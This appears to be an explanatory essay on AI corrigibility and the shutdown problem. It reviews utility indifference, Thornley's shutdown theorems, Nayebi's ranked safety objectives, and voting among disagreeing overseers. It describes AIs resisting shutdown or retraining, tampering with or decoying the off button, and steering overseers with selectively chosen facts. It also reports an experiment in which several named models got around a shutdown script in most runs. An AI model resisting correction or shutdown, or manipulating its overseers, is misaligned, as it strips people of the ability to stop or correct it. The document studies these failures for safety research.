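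This would do little harm if the AI ended up with the correct goal, but its way of learning may be wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that is told to maximize everyone's internal satisfaction and left to find out what produces it. The programmers expect to correct it by saying they are dissatisfied. Instead, the AI investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a simpler example, an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color but isn't quite sure which color that is. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask people about the color, but not to ask whether they want paperclips.

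Programmers could try to replace the faulty learning rule, but the AI would have the same reason to resist this as to resist a new goal. So uncertainty alone doesn't remove the need to specify values, because developers must still specify a rule that leads to the right ones, although Arbital accepts that such a rule may be much simpler than the values themselves. The objection applies most strongly to a very capable AI that can foresee what it will learn. For a less capable AI, asking may be the best option, which would give its developers time to find faults in the rule.

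### The conditions for a correctable AI

An AI could instead accept correction whether or not it expected to learn anything from it. Soares and colleagues tried to write a utility function with this result for the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button. They wanted it to meet five conditions:

1. The AI shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
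3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. Any new systems it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious way to make an AI accept shutdown is to give it one payoff for its normal goal and another for shutting down on command, but this can give it a reason to influence whether people press the shutdown button. Suppose the normal goal is worth 100. If shutting down is worth 20, the AI gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 150, the AI gains by getting them to press it, and might behave badly on purpose so that they do.

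Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference technique adjusts the payoff for shutting down so that the AI always expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues prove that an AI with their version of this adjustment will shut down on command, but won't sacrifice even the slightest progress toward its normal goal to keep new systems obedient. An AI writing software for construction machinery, for example, wouldn't spend a minute making the machines respond to the button.

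The adjustment also gives the AI an incentive to cause its own shutdown whenever it gets bad news. Suppose the AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The AI could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button after tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the AI gets 10, and the adjustment would give it the same 10 for being shut down after tails. Building the arm is therefore worth 10, so the AI does better by building it than by just watching. Soares and colleagues think a different form of reasoning might fix this, but they find the problem about new systems harder.

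"Shut down" also needs a definition. An AI halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby by stopping all its machines at once. If it took the building down first, parts of the AI would have to keep running for hours or days. Developers need some idea of which way of stopping is safe, though this is much less than a full account of human values.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

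Soares and colleagues studied agents that maximize a utility function. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about a wider class of agents.

| Theorem | What the agent must be like | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| First | Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available. Its preferences are transitive. It thinks at least one step ahead. It prefers a higher chance of what it prefers. It is indifferent to shifts of probability between prospects it likes equally. It doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself. | If it prefers the button unpressed, it tries to prevent pressing. If it prefers the button pressed, it tries to cause pressing. |
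| Second | Its preferences are transitive, complete and independent of what else is available. | If it has no preference between X and Y, anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y. |
| Third | It meets the premises of the second theorem and is patient. It is indifferent between histories with the same results at each step and the same shutdown time. | It will sometimes give up results now to prevent or cause shutdown later, and more so the more patient it is. |

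The first theorem covers cases where the agent loses nothing by tampering with the button. In the second, "complete" means that the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley illustrates the second theorem with an agent that can have a short or a long run. In a run of either length, it can discover from zero to five facts, and it always prefers to discover more. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, the agent can lack a preference in at most six. In the other 30 or more, it cares which run it gets, and so whether someone presses the button. For the third theorem, Thornley adds that a useful agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at the next step to discovering 50 now. An agent with that preference will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

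None of these premises refers to human values. Developers can avoid the theorems' conclusions only by building an agent that violates at least one premise and is still useful. They could train an agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts they could be sure it had learned to avoid every kind. An agent trained not to block the button might still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one.

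Thornley (2025) develops another option, giving up completeness. The agent prefers five facts to four if both runs have the same length, but has no preference between runs of different lengths. It therefore has no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Cullen and colleagues have trained small agents to behave like this in simple grid games, where they collect coins efficiently but choose at random how long to play. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this can make an agent much less useful. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers a hundred, the agent will still choose the short game about half the time. This loss matters less if people decide how long the agent runs.

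Giving up completeness requires very little knowledge of human values, since the agent only has to compare lengths of time. But it addresses only shutdown, which is one part of corrigibility. An agent that is neutral about when it stops could still resist retraining that would leave it running with a different goal.

### Criticism and tests

Thorstad also argues that Thornley's first theorem leaves out the important fact that people ask the agent to shut down. A dog may want to keep eating something disgusting and still drop it when its owner says so. An urgent request should raise an agent's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, and if the agent cares at all about what people want, it won't be indifferent between obeying the request and tampering with the shutdown button. Thornley's argument that full alignment is hard doesn't show that an agent would ignore an emphatic warning. Thorstad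 notes that his own dog sometimes disobeys him but isn't a danger to him.

This is a fair criticism of the step from Thornley's theorems to catastrophe. A rough concern for people may be enough to make an agent take such a warning seriously. But part of the criticism depends on the request changing the agent's estimate of the consequences, as in the off-switch game, so it is weaker if the agent is very confident and thinks people often panic for no reason.

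Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

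These results suggest that the models were mostly unsure which instruction mattered more, a problem that a clearer instruction can fix. They provide little evidence about an AI that understands the instruction and has a strong reason to disobey it. Thorstad adds that the experiment used only one task, and that continuing it did no harm. *ShutdownMod* (2026) aims to broaden the evidence by turning any record of an agent's work on a task into a shutdown test.

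### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, begins by proving that no single reward score can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the AI can tamper with its own reward, and the score mistakenly counts some disasters as good. His alternative is to give the AI five separate scores and rank them:

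1. Deference. The AI gets +1 for proposing an action and waiting, and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off.
2. Switch access. It loses points for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness. It gets +1 if everything it tells the overseer is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact. It loses points for changing how well it could achieve various other goals, which is meant to discourage irreversible actions.
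5. Usefulness. It gets points for doing its task, up to a fixed limit.

The AI maximizes a weighted sum of these scores. The weights have to differ enough that gains on the lower objectives can't make up for a loss on a higher one. Suppose they are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and usefulness ranges from −1 to 1. Acting without permission lowers the deference score by 2, which costs 20 points. Going from the worst to the best possible scores on truthfulness, impact and usefulness would gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19. Acting can't score higher than waiting on switch access, because waiting leaves the switch as it was.

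Nayebi proves that in a single round, an AI with suitable weights always waits for permission, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and minimizes its measured impact. Within those limits, it is as useful as possible. Mistakes by the overseer don't change this, because the AI gets its deference score for waiting, whatever the overseer decides. In the earlier example with 95% confidence and a 20% error rate, it would wait and accept an average loss of 1.1. Learning more about people wouldn't weaken its reason to wait, so this design avoids the problem of fully updated deference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines similar ideas. Non-Archimedean utilities are those in which no amount of one good can outweigh another.

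An AI that always waits for permission can still do harm if its overseer approves harmful actions. To prove that people will benefit on average, Nayebi adds two conditions from *Human Control* (2023). "Vigilance" means the overseer switches the AI off whenever the available information suggests that continuing would be worse. "Caution" means that switching the AI off at the start does no harm on average.

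Nayebi also extends the design to many rounds, to new agents that inherit the same objectives, and to imperfectly learned scores. He proves an upper limit on the chance that the AI will act without permission, lie or do something irreversible. But the proof requires the safety margins to exceed anything the AI could gain in later rounds. Its inequalities can all hold only if the AI values a reward one round ahead at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Such an AI is extremely impatient, which Thornley's third theorem suggests would limit its usefulness. The guarantee that people benefit over many rounds is even narrower, because it is nontrivial only if the AI's worst safe round is at least as useful as the best round possible.

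Even a sound design doesn't help if an attacker changes the AI's objectives. Nayebi proves that no program can correctly determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves exactly when some other program finishes running. A test that always worked on such agents could also determine whether any program will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The result doesn't prevent developers from proving that a particular agent is safe. Nayebi also shows that they can efficiently check an agent's behavior over a limited number of steps, but such a check can't rule out misbehavior afterward.

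### How much the design depends on values

Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than human values as a whole. This is mostly true, but the five objectives are not equally neutral.

| Objective | What developers must specify | How much it depends on values |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Who the overseer is and what counts as permission | Little, once people have agreed who has authority |
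| Switch access | What counts as a working switch | Little |
| Truthfulness | Which statements count as true | Little for plain facts |
| Low impact | Which possibilities the AI should preserve | A good deal |
| Usefulness | What the AI should accomplish | A good deal, but people can correct it |

Low impact is the hardest to define neutrally. An AI can't clear out an attic without permanently destroying some things. It can throw away packing paper, but it should keep a grandmother's letters. Nayebi's proofs don't require any particular list of things to preserve, so they would hold even if the list left out the letters. They show that the AI minimizes the impact its developers chose to measure, which may not be the impact people care about.

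The same difficulty arises if corrigibility is the AI's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) gives the example of an AI that finds a refrigerator open. It closes the door and tells its principal, because the principal can warm the food later but can't make spoiled food fresh again. The cold air that has already escaped is also gone for good, so even this seemingly neutral choice requires the AI to know that people care about the food and not the air.

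Truthfulness is also not enough, because an AI could say only true things and still steer the overseer by choosing which facts to mention. Nayebi's vigilance condition would help little if this gradually changed the overseer's standards, since the overseer would then be watching carefully for the wrong things. Preventing this requires an account of how informing people differs from manipulating them. Such an account would be much shorter than a full theory of human values, but nobody has yet stated one precisely enough to prove anything about it.

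Most of the remaining values come from the overseer's judgment. The overseer has to recognize a bad result in time, but doesn't have to write down in advance what makes results bad. This answers the claims that nobody can fully specify human values, as long as mistakes are visible and reversible. It also means the AI will be no better than its overseer. In Potham and Harms' training examples, an AI that refuses an order to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust counts as failing to be corrigible. They recommend separate technical limits to prevent some harmful actions whatever the principal says, and somebody has to decide those limits.

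### When overseers disagree

Most of this work assumes a single overseer, or several who agree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second human to future work, and Thornley assumes for simplicity that people all want the same things. Potham and Harms list oversight by teams as a long-term research topic. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that authority to override a governing AI must belong to identifiable human institutions, but institutions have members who disagree. The comparison below applies standard voting theory to disagreement among overseers and isn't an established result about corrigible AI.

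Stopping an AI or letting it continue is a choice between two options, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. Majority rule works well here. In 1952, Kenneth May proved that with two options it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes. It must treat all voters alike and both options alike. If a voter switches to an option that is tied or ahead, that option must win outright.

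But overseers may not want to treat stopping and continuing alike, because stopping an AI unnecessarily is often less harmful than failing to prevent a disaster. Suppose three overseers independently judge whether an AI is dangerous, and each is right 80% of the time.

| Rule | Chance of stopping a dangerous AI | Chance of stopping a safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Any one overseer can stop it | 99.2% | 48.8% |
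| A majority decides | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| The highest-ranked overseer decides | 80% | 20% |

Letting any one overseer veto an AI stops nearly every dangerous AI but also almost half of the safe ones. Ranking the overseers stops fewer dangerous AIs and more safe ones than majority rule does, because it leaves out what two of the overseers know. Ranking could still be the best choice if the highest-ranked overseer is a much better judge than the others or if there is no time for a vote.

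Choosing a new goal for the AI is harder, because there are usually more than two possibilities. Suppose three overseers rank the goals ABC, BCA and CAB, as in Condorcet's paradox, and the AI currently has goal A. Overseers 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so they vote to retrain it to pursue C. Overseers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so they vote to retrain it again to pursue B. Overseers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so they vote to retrain it a third time, which returns it to its original goal. Making the AI more corrigible wouldn't help, because it already accepted every correction.

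Requiring a two-thirds majority wouldn't stop the cycle, since two of the three overseers supported each change. Limiting the number of votes would stop it, but the result would then depend on the limit. Starting from A, the overseers would end at C after one vote and at B after two. An AI that preferred one of these goals might influence the result just by choosing which day to report a problem. If everything it reported was true, Nayebi's truthfulness score would stay at +1.

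If every overseer could veto a new goal, the cycle would end immediately, because each goal is some overseer's first choice and that overseer would block any change from it. The AI would keep whatever goal its developers first gave it, even if the other two overseers wanted to change it. A veto therefore makes an AI easy to stop but hard to retrain. Ranking the overseers, as in a principal hierarchy, avoids both the cycle and the deadlock because the highest-ranked person's preference prevails. If that person is overseer 1, the AI keeps goal A, and overseer 1 gains power over everyone the AI affects.

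Overseers could use one rule for stopping the AI and another for retraining it. For example, any one of them might be able to stop it, while a majority chose its next goal in a single vote. They would have to agree in advance on how to break ties, but not on a full account of human values. The AI would stay off while they argued, which would be acceptable for a research assistant but not for an AI that runs a hospital's ventilators.
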